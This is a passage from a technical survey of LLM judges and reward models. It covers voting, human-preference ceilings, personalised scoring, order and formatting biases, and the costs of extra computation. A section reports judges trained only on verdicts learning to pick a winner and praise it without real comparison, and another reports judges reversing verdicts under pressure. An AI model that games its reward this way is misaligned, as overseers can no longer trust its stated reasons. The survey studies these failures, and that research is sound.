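The result depends on strong assumptions: a linear task, plentiful training data, independent answers and a judge with a fixed error and no randomness. Halder and Pehlevan also tested older language models on grade-school mathematics. They again found a best number of candidates with a weak judge, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, but with a reward model specialized in mathematics, the error fell almost steadily as the number of candidates grew. They describe these tests as qualitative support, so a developer can't use the formula to calculate how many responses to generate for a real judge.

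### Choosing among all the candidates at once

A judge can also read all the candidates in one prompt and pick the best, as introduced in *GenSelect* (2025). For eight candidates, this takes one judgement instead of seven, but small models do it badly without training. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for choosing a correct solution from up to sixteen. Each training prompt contained at least one correct solution, but no more than half were correct. The table shows accuracy when choosing among eight solutions written by the original Qwen3-1.7B.

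| Method | AIME 2025 (maths) | HMMT 2025 (maths) | LiveCodeBench (code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single solution, no selection | 37.9% | 25.0% | 33.5% |
| Most common answer | 52.6% | 25.0% | – |
| Untrained selector, 1.7B | 38.3% | 26.7% | 34.7% |
| Selector trained on maths, 1.7B | 54.2% | 36.3% | 36.5% |
| Untrained selector, 8B | 55.4% | 38.8% | 41.2% |
| Perfect selector | 60.0% | 53.3% | 45.6% |

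Training brought the small selector close to an untrained one almost five times its size on mathematics, but not on code. The trained selector also worked on solutions from stronger models. When Qwen3-8B wrote the AIME solutions, the trained selector reached 78.3%, the same as the 8-billion-parameter selector. Its lead over choosing the most common answer is less impressive. The lead is 1.6 points, or about half a problem, since AIME has only 30 problems a year. Its lead on HMMT is much clearer.

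Putting more candidates in one prompt leaves less room for reasoning about each. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) tests a compromise in which a model scores its own solutions in random groups of four and averages the scores over several regroupings. With 128 candidates, this beat the better of pointwise scoring and a pairwise method by 2 to 7 points on mathematics and puzzles, but gave similar peak accuracy on code. Groups of eight made the scores more consistent but also increased systematic errors on code.

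The pairwise method in that comparison came from *V1* (2026), which concentrates on pairs whose order is uncertain. *V1* reports that this works better than choosing pairs at random, whereas Buvanesh and colleagues found that random pairs gave more consistent rankings for the same amount of computation. Their grouped scores are also more practical for GRPO than a selector that only picks a winner, because GRPO needs a score for every candidate.

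## How much closer to human preferences the extra computation brings a reward model

Extra computation often adds less than three percentage points to a judge's accuracy in predicting which response people chose. Better training data has raised agreement with people by more than that on one large test, and so has giving the judge information about the person whose choice it is predicting.

### Three targets behind one accuracy figure

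A reward model's reported accuracy often averages over labels from people, answer-checking programs and other language models. For example, a quarter of DeepSeek-GRM's average comes from RMB. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 rated the responses in that test and people then verified the data.

A reward model can meet one of these standards and fail another. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a scalar model only on people's preferences about code. On JudgeBench's coding questions, it picked the correct program 54.8% of the time, little better than guessing. This is probably because the annotators' instructions covered comments and coding style as well as correctness, while JudgeBench scores only correctness. Using a language model's labels instead of people's carries over that model's biases, such as GPT-4's preference for its own responses.

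The table separates DeepSeek-GRM's results by the source of the labels. The scalar model in the first row started from the same language model and used the same training data, as far as its format allowed.

| Reward model | RewardBench (mixed labels) | PPE, human votes | PPE, checkable answers | RMB (GPT-4 ratings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model, one pass | 81.7% | 68.3% | 66.7% | 57.9% |
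| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgement | 86.0% | 64.7% | 59.8% | 69.0% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes | 88.5% | 65.3% | 60.4% | 69.0% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 samples and filter | 90.4% | 67.2% | 63.2% | 70.3% |

Going from one judgement to 32 raised agreement with people's votes from 64.7% to 65.3%. The filter, a second model that discards the judgements it rates as less reliable, brought agreement to 67.2%. The scalar model reached 68.3% in a single pass.

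The scalar model's overall average is lower than DeepSeek-GRM's only because of RewardBench and RMB. Without RMB, the scalar model averages 72.2%, compared with 71.4% for DeepSeek-GRM with 32 votes and 73.6% with the filter.

Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek tested three other designs on the human votes. A pairwise judge scored 64.2%, a pairwise model that outputs a number scored 65.8%, and the hybrid that writes a critique before its number scored 67.1%. All the models that output a number agreed with people more often than either judge that gave its verdict in words.

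On this test, other judges gained just as little from voting. The two J1 judges improved by 0.3 and 0.7 points with 32 votes. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), which introduced PPE, tested an ensemble of judges that are now long out of date. The ensemble matched 68.6% of human votes, while the best single judge matched 67.7%.

### Why PandaLM Test shows a larger gain

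Reasoning and voting helped more on PandaLM Test. DirectJudge-32B, which gives only an answer, agreed with the human annotators on 76.7% of pairs. Its reasoning counterpart, RRM-32B, agreed on 78.8%, and on 80.2% with sixteen votes. For the 7-billion-parameter models, adding reasoning raised agreement from 70.3% to 72.9%, and sixteen votes raised it to 75.9%. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, a scalar model from 2024, scored 76.6% in one pass, about the same as DirectJudge-32B and slightly higher than RRM-7B with sixteen votes.

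The two tests measure different kinds of judgement. PPE's human votes come from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous responses to their own question and vote by whatever standard they like. PandaLM's annotators labelled qualities such as clarity, formality and adherence to instructions. The prompt for RRMs lists similar qualities, including how well a response follows instructions and how detailed it is. A judge can check a response against such a list point by point, but it can't work out a Chatbot Arena voter's taste that way.

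PPE's pairs are probably also harder to tell apart. Frick and colleagues chose responses from 20 popular, high-performing models, most of them already trained on human feedback, because they expected such responses to be difficult for reward models. The questions cover more than 121 languages.

Some of the difference could come from the judges, because DeepSeek-GRM and the RRMs were not compared on the same human-labelled test. But J1 also learned to reason, which raised the larger model's agreement with PPE's votes by only 0.4 points. On HelpSteer3's human labels, the long-trace judge in *Think-RM* beat a scalar model by 1.4 points. So the type of question and how people label it seem to matter at least as much as the choice of judge.

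### The ceiling set by human disagreement

People often disagree about which response is better, which limits the score any judge can reach. If 75% of raters prefer response A, a judge that picks A agrees with 75% of them, and no amount of reasoning or voting by the judge can raise that figure.

A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with one another. If 75% of raters prefer A and 25% prefer B, two randomly chosen raters agree only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). A judge that always sides with the majority agrees with a randomly chosen rater 75% of the time.

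For a whole test, the ceiling is the average size of the majority. Suppose raters split 95 to 5 on half the pairs and 75 to 25 on the other half. The ceiling is then 85%. If a judge finds the majority's choice on a share c of each kind of pair, its measured accuracy is

0.85c + 0.15(1 − c) = 0.15 + 0.70c

When measured against single votes, a judge that picks the majority's choice 75% of the time scores 67.5%, and one that picks it 80% of the time scores 71.0%. The five-point improvement shrinks to 3.5 points because a judge that sides with the majority is marked wrong when the single vote differs. This may explain part of the difference between PPE and PandaLM.

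Asking several people about each pair reduces this problem. When 75% of raters prefer A, a judge that picks A matches a single rater's label 75% of the time, but it matches the majority label of three randomly chosen raters 84.4% of the time.

Researchers can estimate the ceiling from how often two raters agree. If they agree on a share a of pairs, the ceiling for matching a single vote lies between

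a and (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

Mahan and colleagues recount an early finding that experts agreed with each other about 80% of the time, which implies a ceiling between 80% and 89% on a reward model's accuracy. The ceiling is at the low end if people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and at the high end if every pair divides them in the same proportion.

Measured agreement depends heavily on the questions and on how researchers treat disputed labels. In a check of the labels for Skywork-Reward-V2, human annotation alone reached 81% agreement on objective questions and 76% on subjective ones, compared with 75% and 63% for language models alone. HelpSteer3 has a weighted kappa of 0.89 (kappa corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect agreement). Wang and colleagues calculated this after keeping only the three most similar ratings of each pair and removing pairs on which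 even those three differed widely. This filtering makes the labels more reliable but leaves out many of the questions that divide people most.

PPE records only one human vote per pair, so nobody can calculate directly from it the highest accuracy a reward model could reach. The best score by a reward model gives a lower bound, provided that the model hasn't seen the test data. A scalar model in the Skywork-Reward-V2 family reached 79.8%, which suggests that DeepSeek-GRM, at 67.2%, still had at least twelve points to gain. Human disagreement therefore can't be the main reason that DeepSeek-GRM's 32 votes helped so little. More likely, the model made the same mistakes in most of its samples.

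### Better training data as an alternative

Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI tried to improve the labels instead of spending more computation on each score. They collected 40 million response pairs from public datasets. In the first stage, annotators checked a sample of the pairs using search engines and AI assistants, but made the final decisions themselves. Language models then labelled similar pairs, with human-checked examples in the prompt. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels, looked for pairs like the ones it got wrong, and labelled those too. They went through this cycle eight times.

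In the second stage, language models and the trained reward models checked the remaining pairs without further human work. This left 26 million pairs for training scalar models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

On PPE's human votes, the smallest model scored 65.3%, the same as the 27-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM with 32 votes. The 1.7-billion-parameter version scored 67.6%, slightly more than DeepSeek-GRM with its filter. Of the 8-billion-parameter models, the one built on Qwen3 scored 70.6% and the one built on Llama 3.1 scored 77.3%. An experimental version of the Llama model, also trained on rejected pairs with their labels reversed, scored 79.8%.

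The Llama scores should be read with some caution. The two 8-billion-parameter models were trained on the same 26 million pairs, yet their scores differ by 6.7 points, which is more than long reasoning and sixteen votes together added to the 7-billion-parameter judge's score on PandaLM Test. The researchers removed training examples that overlapped with test prompts, and a stricter check found no remaining contamination. But these checks don't remove the advantage of training on conversations similar to those in the test. The Qwen3 version scored lower than the Llama version, but still well above DeepSeek-GRM and J1.

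The quality of the labels mattered more than their number. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the first reward model. The researchers also compared three ways of using annotators by the average score across several benchmarks, only some of which record human preferences. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the average by 0.4 points. Giving annotators notes on what the user probably wanted raised it by 1.1 points, and letting them use search engines and AI assistants as well raised it by 3.2.

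This project also used test-time computation, but to label the training data. Several language models, each sampled repeatedly, voted on each label. Without human-checked examples, this improved the reward model by only 0.1 points. Including similar examples that people had checked added another 0.9 points. Voting on training labels seems to have the same limitation as voting on a judge's verdicts, since it can't supply information about people's preferences that the models lack.

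Better data and longer reasoning have brought similar improvements on other tests. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 20,000 pairs to give its verdict either immediately or after reasoning. The table compares the trained model with the Skywork model built on Qwen3-8B.

| Reward model | Training pairs | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
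| Verdict at once | 20,000 | 87.5% | 80.3% | 65.1% |
| Verdict after reasoning | 20,000 | 91.9% | 88.2% | 72.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 26 million | 93.7% | 82.6% | 73.4% |

On average, the judge scored 6.6 points higher when it reasoned than when it gave an immediate verdict. Skywork's scalar model, which was trained on far more data, scored 5.6 points higher than the immediate verdict. The reasoning judge beat Skywork's model only on RM-Bench. None of the three tests consists of ordinary users' votes, so the results don't show that reasoning can replace better data for predicting preferences.

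Wang and colleagues found that averaging 32 scores raised the accuracy of their HelpSteer3 reasoning judge on JudgeBench from 75.1% to 78.6%. Accuracy rose from 73.5% to 83.7% on logical reasoning and from 76.2% to 83.3% on coding, stayed the same on mathematics, and fell by 0.6 points on knowledge. The judge had learned entirely from people's preferences, but the gains from averaging on this test came in solving problems.

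Scores on RewardBench 2 have a similar limitation. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) wrote that reward models score about 20 points lower on the new benchmark than on the original RewardBench. They collected new prompts from people instead of reusing prompts from other benchmarks. In most of the test's 1,865 cases, the reward model must find one good response among four, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time (*Beyond Rubrics*, 2026).

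Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 84.1% on RewardBench 2, and the experimental version scored 86.5%. In the same 2025 comparison, Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5%, and a 72-billion-parameter model that checks responses against written criteria scored 82.1%. Although its prompts come from people, RewardBench 2 isn't a test of human preference, because most of its categories, such as factuality, mathematics and following precise instructions, have answers that are right or wrong by a fairly clear standard.

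Newer models are still less accurate on some preferences than on this kind of question. The three frontier models that Hossain and colleagues tested in 2026 averaged 21 points lower on preferences about safety than on pairs from RewardBench 2.

### Predicting one person's preferences

If 75% of people prefer response A, a judge that predicts the general preference will be wrong about the other 25%, but one with information about the person asking could, in principle, be right about both groups. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin et al., ICLR 2026) uses extra computation to predict individual preferences.

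P-GenRM reads the user's current request and a sample of the user's earlier choices between responses. It writes a short description of what the user probably wants in this situation, turns that into weighted criteria and uses them to score each response. It writes a new description for each request because the same person might want short answers while driving but expressive ones in casual conversation.

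Zhang and colleagues first trained the judge to imitate evaluations by OpenAI's o3. They then used GRPO, rewarding the judge for predicting the user's choice and for covering preferences the user had stated but the judge hadn't seen. In a final stage, they gradually added more of the difficult pairs.

When the judge scores a response, it can use extra computation in two ways. It can sample several descriptions of the user, each with its own criteria and scores. It can also score the response as if for other people with similar preferences. To find them, the method sorts users into 50 groups and selects the most similar users from the nearest group. The final score is

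average score for this user + average score for similar users

The table shows how often the 8-billion-parameter P-GenRM correctly predicted users' choices in two datasets. One comes from Chatbot Arena and the other from PRISM, a collection of people's conversations with language models. An earlier project filtered both for users whose preferences were strongly personal and difficult to predict.

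| Evaluations of each response | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for this user | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| 16 for this user | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| 32 for this user | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| 8 for this user, 8 for similar users | 74.9% | 67.4% |
| 16 for this user, 8 for similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 16 for this user, 16 for similar users | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| 8 for similar users only | 66.9% | 57.7% |

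The best setting scored 3.2 points higher than a single evaluation on Chatbot Arena and 2.7 points higher on PRISM. Most of this gain doesn't require evaluations for similar users, since 32 evaluations for the same user added 2.9 and 2.3 points. But with the total fixed at 16 evaluations, replacing half of them with evaluations for similar users added 1.0 and 0.8 points.

The gain on PRISM is about three times its standard error, if the repeated runs are independent. On Chatbot Arena, results vary more between runs and the gain is only 1.3 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

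With sixteen similar users instead of eight, P-GenRM did slightly worse than with a single evaluation. The method chooses the closest matches first, so the additional users probably have less in common with the person asking. The formula also gives similar users half the total weight, however many there are. Their preferences are useful when added to that person's own history, but they don't replace it well.

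Information about the user improved accuracy more than reasoning did. Zhang and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as a judge without training it further. Asking it to reason step by step raised its accuracy by 0.7 points on Chatbot Arena and 0.5 on PRISM. Giving it the user's earlier choices raised accuracy over the basic prompt by 2.2 points on Chatbot Arena and 4.2 on PRISM. Having it infer a description of the user and write criteria raised accuracy over the basic prompt by 5.8 and 6.3 points. With o3 as the judge, this last method raised accuracy from 64.5% to 69.1% on Chatbot Arena and from 56.3% to 63.9% on PRISM.

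A scalar model trained on preferences from the same population also did worse than P-GenRM, scoring 67.2% and 63.3%. P-GenRM's average accuracy was similar for large and small groups of PRISM users, although accuracy for individual groups ranged from 58% to 75%. The evidence is weaker for new users with little history. Zhang and colleagues tested P-GenRM for such users on LaMP-QA, a set of questions with user profiles, but three language models produced the reference rankings, so the result measures agreement with those models.

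Better general training data doesn't seem to remove the need for information about the user. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) used four general reward models, including Skywork-Reward-V2, to choose among many responses to the same request. They scored each chosen response by how closely its wording matched what the user had written, which is only an indirect measure of preference. The chosen responses stopped getting closer to the user's text after a few candidates, even though the larger pools contained much closer matches.

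A ranking model with at most 30 million parameters outperformed all four general reward models on each of nine datasets. It used the language model's internal representations of the request, the user's profile and each response. An 8-billion-parameter reward model did better still after Ma and colleagues trained it on the same personal data, so the general reward models had mainly lacked training on what individual users would write.

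## Errors that more computation leaves in place or makes worse

Extra computation doesn't reduce some of a judge's errors, and it makes a few worse. A judge that reasons at length can accept a mistake in the response it is evaluating, and its repeated votes usually have the same bias toward longer or better formatted text. RRM-32B, for example, was four points less accurate on RewardBench's difficult chat questions than its answer-only counterpart.

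### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

In June 2026, Laddha and colleagues compared very short judgements with long ones, using the 16 small judges (up to 14 billion parameters) from their jury test. As in that test, each judge saw the reference answer and decided whether another model's solution was correct. Judges could write at most 10 tokens in one condition, enough for a one-word verdict, and at most 8,192 in the other. Three of the judges always reason before answering and can't reach a verdict in 10 tokens, so the comparison covers the other 13.

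Quick verdicts were more accurate than reasoning for 8 of the 13 judges on mathematics, while reasoning was more accurate for 8 of the 13 on general questions, which mostly test common sense. The table shows results for six of the judges, averaged over three datasets of each kind.

| Judge | Maths, 10 tokens | Maths, 8,192 tokens | General, 10 tokens | General, 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
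| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.3% | 91.9% | 80.9% | 83.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 94.5% | 86.0% | 58.6% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.6% | 94.1% | 74.8% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.9% | 94.4% | 58.7% | 80.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 92.0% | 83.4% | 75.5% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 95.9% | 93.3% | 86.5% | 85.8% |

The judging behind the mathematics result was unusually easy because the judges were given the correct answer, so much of the task was checking whether two final answers matched. The prompt for quick verdicts also told them to look only at the final answer, so the difference may not be due to length alone. The five judges that did better with reasoning all had 3 billion parameters or fewer, and may have had trouble even with matching.

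On the general questions, reasoning most helped judges whose quick verdicts were poor. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 56.4% to 80.3% on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, and Qwen3-4B's from 71.4% to 94.6% on WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to. For the four judges with the best quick verdicts overall, reasoning changed average accuracy on these questions by less than one percentage point. Laddha and colleagues attribute the gains to questions that need step-by-step interpretation. But the judges had the correct option here too, so part of the gain may come from working out which option the solution had chosen.

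Reasoning reduced accuracy most for Qwen2.5-3B, which fell from 96.0% to 85.5% on one set of grade-school mathematics problems. Its errors were concentrated on solutions with partly correct reasoning and a wrong final answer. The judge followed the steps, accepted them as plausible and then accepted the answer. For example, a solution might correctly calculate that a shop sold 60 items but omit the 12 returns that should be subtracted. A judge that compares 60 with the reference answer of 48 rejects the solution immediately, but one that retraces the steps may also leave out the returns.

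*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) points to a similar effect. Judges received answers either alone or with a chain of reasoning. On one set of questions, where only about 36% of the answers were correct, Qwen3-8B accepted 63.8% of the answers when given them alone and 93.6% when also given the reasoning. With the reasoning, it rejected almost no correct answers, but the wrong answers it accepted rose from 36.8% to 58.4% of all answers.

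Reasoning helps much more when the judge has no reference answer. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-4B compare pairs of responses from RewardBench's Reasoning category. It was right 77.1% of the time without reasoning and 96.1% with it. Giving the non-reasoning judge a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved nearly half of that gain, raising its accuracy to 85.7%. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) also found the largest gains in domains that need reasoning. Larger judges gained less because their verdicts without reasoning were already better.

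Reasoning improved some judges' accuracy, but not on safety questions. Qwen3-1.7B scored about 72% on these with or without reasoning, but 84.5% when Jayarao and colleagues gave it a written rubric and turned reasoning off.

A longer trace can also give a misleading instruction more influence. Laddha and colleagues tested five judges with six extra instructions, such as to be strict or lenient. Phi-4-mini's accuracy varied by 1.1 points across the six instructions when it gave quick verdicts and by 11.7 points when it reasoned first, mainly because the strict instruction then led it to reject correct solutions. Reasoning made three of the five judges more sensitive to such instructions and the other two less sensitive.

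Reasoning does not always make a judge's scores agree more closely with human ratings. Laddha and colleagues compared Phi-4 with Phi-4-Reasoning, a version trained to reason at length. On 80 conversations that two larger language models had scored, the reasoning version had a rank correlation of 0.57 with those scores, compared with 0.22 for Phi-4. On 1,600 summaries that people had rated, the reasoning version's correlation with the ratings was slightly lower, at 0.48 compared with 0.52 for Phi-4.

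### The order of the responses

Pairwise judges vary widely in how often their verdicts change with the order of the responses. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) presented 1,120 pairs in both orders. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of them, Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 44.4% and Llama-3-8B on 76.2%.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, instead concludes that order bias is negligible in current models. Five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, each chose the first and second responses at rates that differed by at most 4 percentage points. But the test used pairs of identical responses and allowed ties, so a judge that detected the match could declare a tie. Responses that differ slightly are a harder test. Pan and colleagues report that order matters most when two responses are close in quality.

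Even the direction of the bias can vary. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 compared pairs of summaries and chose the second one in 87% of the 908 cases classed as biased. GPT-4o-mini did the same in 83% of its 329 cases. But in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response, which won the majority of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. A developer therefore can't correct for order by applying a fixed penalty to one position.

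The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders, keep the verdict if the two agree and otherwise call a tie. This removes the advantage of a position but doesn't identify the better response. When Whitehouse and colleagues swapped the responses, their larger J1 judge changed its verdict on 21.9% of PPE's checkable pairs, which would all become ties. Soumik found that judging both orders raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human labels by 4.7 points on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, but made three judges less accurate on LLMBar. A tie always counts as an error on LLMBar because every pair has a better response, whereas people can label an MT-Bench pair as a tie.

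Voting helps with order bias only if the developer varies the order. Suppose a judge chooses the better response 80% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. If the better response always comes second, more votes make the wrong verdict more likely. Splitting the votes evenly between the two orders raises the average to 60%, so with enough votes the majority will usually be right. Whitehouse and colleagues found that drawing more samples increased the share of pairs that J1 judged correctly in both orders.

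Reasoning reduces order bias but doesn't remove it. When Jayarao and colleagues swapped the responses, Qwen3-4B gave the same verdict 83.4% of the time without reasoning and 91.3% with it. Consistency rose by 20 points on mathematics and code but didn't change on ordinary chat. Training J1's smaller judge to reason reduced order-dependent verdicts from 44.1% to 36.8%.

Presentation order still affects newer models. In *Tampered ML* (2026), judges compared a machine-learning research proposal with a copy with a planted flaw, and they often identified the original in only one of the two orders. When the original came second, several models also wrote longer reasoning traces and reported less confidence.

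### Length, style and confident tone

Soumik also wrote pairs of responses with the same content in different forms. In one set, one response was about 2.8 times as long as the other. In another, one response used Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, and the other was plain prose. An unbiased judge should rate these pairs as ties. The table shows how often each judge chose the longer or formatted response, minus how often it chose the other.

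| Judge | Longer response | Formatted response |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Any gain in readability from the formatting explains little of the difference. On 30 of these pairs, two annotators preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o preferred it 73% to 97% of the time.

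Swapping the order of the responses can't fix either bias, because the longer response is still longer in the other position. Soumik's formatting scores average over both orders. Voting shouldn't fix these biases, because they are systematic.

Soumik's judges already gave reasons with their verdicts, so asking for reasons isn't enough to remove these biases. Reasoning does help somewhat with length. Jayarao and colleagues had a language model pad the worse response in each pair and measured how often the judge's verdict stayed the same. Qwen3-4B kept its verdict 73.9% of the time without reasoning and 83.5% with it, but only 71.9% with reasoning on the difficult chat questions. The evidence on style is less direct. Judges with long traces tend to do better on RM-Bench, which tests resistance to misleading style, but they also do better there on mathematics and code, where reasoning helps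 anyway.

Scalar reward models also have length biases, which can favor either concise or verbose solutions. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested such models on choosing between correct and incorrect solutions to grade-school math problems. A Llama-based model with 8 billion parameters was right 81.2% of the time when the correct solution was concise but only 56.2% when it was verbose. A model built on the older DeBERTa network had the opposite bias. Correcting for length raised the Llama-based model's accuracy on verbose correct solutions to 75.5% without reducing it on concise ones.

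None of these experiments isolates the effect of a confident tone. In the closest test, Jayarao and colleagues gave the judge an unsupported claim that 90% of people preferred one of the responses. Qwen3-4B's consistency was 86.6% without reasoning and 91.8% with it. Confident claims inside a response may be harder to resist, because the judge has to check them against the rest of the text.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

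A user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips, with the message that playing in advance relieves stress. A human expert preferred the second of two responses because the first omitted the product's name, used hashtags and exceeded the length limit, though the expert noted that the second left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose the second response. o3 checked the length and identified the missing name. o3-mini cited the emoji and the heading "Under 100 Characters" as strengths, without checking whether the heading was true. It chose correctly, but the same reasoning would have favoured any response with that heading.

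Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, use this example to introduce a measure they call rationale consistency. They started with HelpSteer3, whose annotators had explained their preferences, and had GPT-5 split each explanation into separate, specific reasons. They kept examples with three to seven reasons. The judge then lists its own five main reasons, and another language model matches them with the human ones. Each reason can be matched only once, so a single vague statement can't cover several specific points. The score is

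rationale consistency = average of (total match score / number of human reasons)

Each of the expert's reasons scores 1 if the model fully matches it and 0 if the model omits it, contradicts it or gives only a generic reason. In the advertising example, o3 matched three of the expert's four reasons and scored 75%, while o3-mini scored zero.

Across all the examples, o3-mini chose the preferred response about as often as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Similarly, Gemini 3 Flash had much lower rationale consistency than Gemini 3 Pro. The best of the 19 models scored only about 0.4 on this measure. Changing the matching model made little difference, and the judges ranked similarly on a separate set of creative-writing examples with different annotators.

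A judge can score low even when its reasons are sound. Annotators write down only some of what they notice, so a judge loses credit for a good reason that they left out. Also, a judge limited to five reasons can score at most 71% when the annotators gave seven. Comparisons between judges are therefore more informative than absolute scores. Wang and colleagues call the mismatch "deceptive alignment", a term that usually refers to a model hiding its aims, but their measure only compares stated reasons.

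They then trained judges with GRPO on a reward that multiplies two parts. The first is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so a wrong verdict earns no reward even if the reasons are good. The second measures how well the judge's reasons match the annotators' reasons, with more credit for matches that come early in the judge's list. Suppose the annotators gave four reasons and the judge gives three. If the judge's first and third reasons match, the second part is (1/1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42. If its second and third match, the second part is (1/2 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.29.

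| Training | HelpSteer3 reasons | Creative-writing reasons | Reasons that praise one response without comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.25 | 0.24 | 17.8% |
| Reward for the verdict only | 0.21 | 0.17 | 62.0% |
| Reward for verdict and reasons | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.05% |

Rewarding only the judge's verdicts during training made its reasons worse. A lucky shortcut received the same reward as a close comparison of the responses, so the judge learned to pick a winner and praise it. Rewarding the reasons as well prevented this, although on creative writing it barely improved on the untrained model. It also made verdicts more accurate than rewarding verdicts alone did. For the judge with 30 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 87.1% on RM-Bench and from 75.7% to 82.0% on JudgeBench.

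Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern with RIGHTDIFF, both on HelpSteer3 and on the tests described earlier. Correct verdicts without matching evidence rose from 10.8% to 22.5% when training rewarded only the verdict, and fell to 4.6% when it also rewarded agreement with the model-written reference evidence.

*Tampered ML* reports better results for recent general-purpose models. It examined cases in which a judge recognised the unaltered proposal in only one order, so a correct verdict might have been luck. The more capable models named the planted flaw in more than 86% of their correct verdicts in these cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 92.0%. A single planted flaw is easier to match than the several reasons behind a preference. These models also hadn't been trained narrowly on verdicts, which had damaged the smaller judges' reasons.

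### Challenges and debate

Some methods use extra computation to have a judge reconsider its verdict, which helps only if it corrects more mistakes than it introduces. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) tested how often two 2024 models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, changed their verdicts on 100 pairs of responses. Asking the same question again changed 2 of 200 verdicts, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none. The researchers then pressed the judges to choose the response they had rejected, by expressing doubt, saying that experts disagreed or offering an argument. The judges reversed 49% of their verdicts, and 74% when the challenge cited experts.

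Where human labels were available, 64% of these reversals moved away from the response people preferred. When the challenges cited experts, agreement with people fell from 67% to 48%. Every verdict came with a stated confidence of at least 70 out of 100, so confidence didn't predict which ones would change.

A second test suggests that the judges weren't simply obeying the challenge. Dutta and Moharir chose which response to argue for without regard to the first verdict, so about half of the challenges supported that verdict. The judges changed 19.4% of their verdicts but didn't move towards the response that the challenge favoured, which implies that they switched about a fifth of the time whether the challenge agreed with them or not. That rate is much lower than the 49% for opposing challenges in the first test, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Judges that debate one another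 face such challenges, but ordinary reward models don't, because they give a verdict only once.

Laddha and colleagues found that debate between judges lowered accuracy in all seven combinations of judges they tested with the full token limit. Three judges first gave independent verdicts on whether a solution was correct. If they disagreed, they criticised one another's reasoning and revised their verdicts for up to five rounds, and a majority vote settled any remaining disagreement. Three copies of Qwen3-4B at different temperatures reached 87.0% accuracy, compared with 87.8% for one copy alone. A debate between Qwen3-4B and two weaker models reached 84.5%.

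The harm came from cases where the judges disagreed at first. In 35% to 40% of those cases in the debate between copies of Qwen3-4B, incorrect arguments from the other judges persuaded a judge that had been right. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a verdict of correct or incorrect gives the judges little to discuss, so a confident mistake can spread easily. Debate may work better for open-ended judgements, where judges can point out different strengths and weaknesses. Laddha and colleagues cite ChatEval, a 2024 system in which debate improved the evaluation of open-ended answers.

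## What the extra computation costs and how to spend it selectively

The gain in a judge's accuracy may not justify the extra computation. A training run needs a score for every response the policy generates, and a judge that reasons about each one can use as much computation as the policy does. Most of this computation goes to generating reasoning traces, so developers can reduce it substantially by generating traces only for difficult cases or by making them shorter.

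### Counting the tokens

For one prompt, the amount of text a judge writes is

tokens = responses × judgements per response × samples per judgement × tokens per sample

Suppose each sample takes 982 tokens, the average that *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports for one of its judges. For a GRPO group of eight responses, a full round robin has 28 comparisons, or 3.5 per response.

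| Scheme for 8 responses | Judgements | Tokens with one sample | Tokens with 8 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 8 | 7,900 | 63,000 |
| Round robin | 28 | 27,500 | 220,000 |
| Round robin in both orders | 56 | 55,000 | 440,000 |

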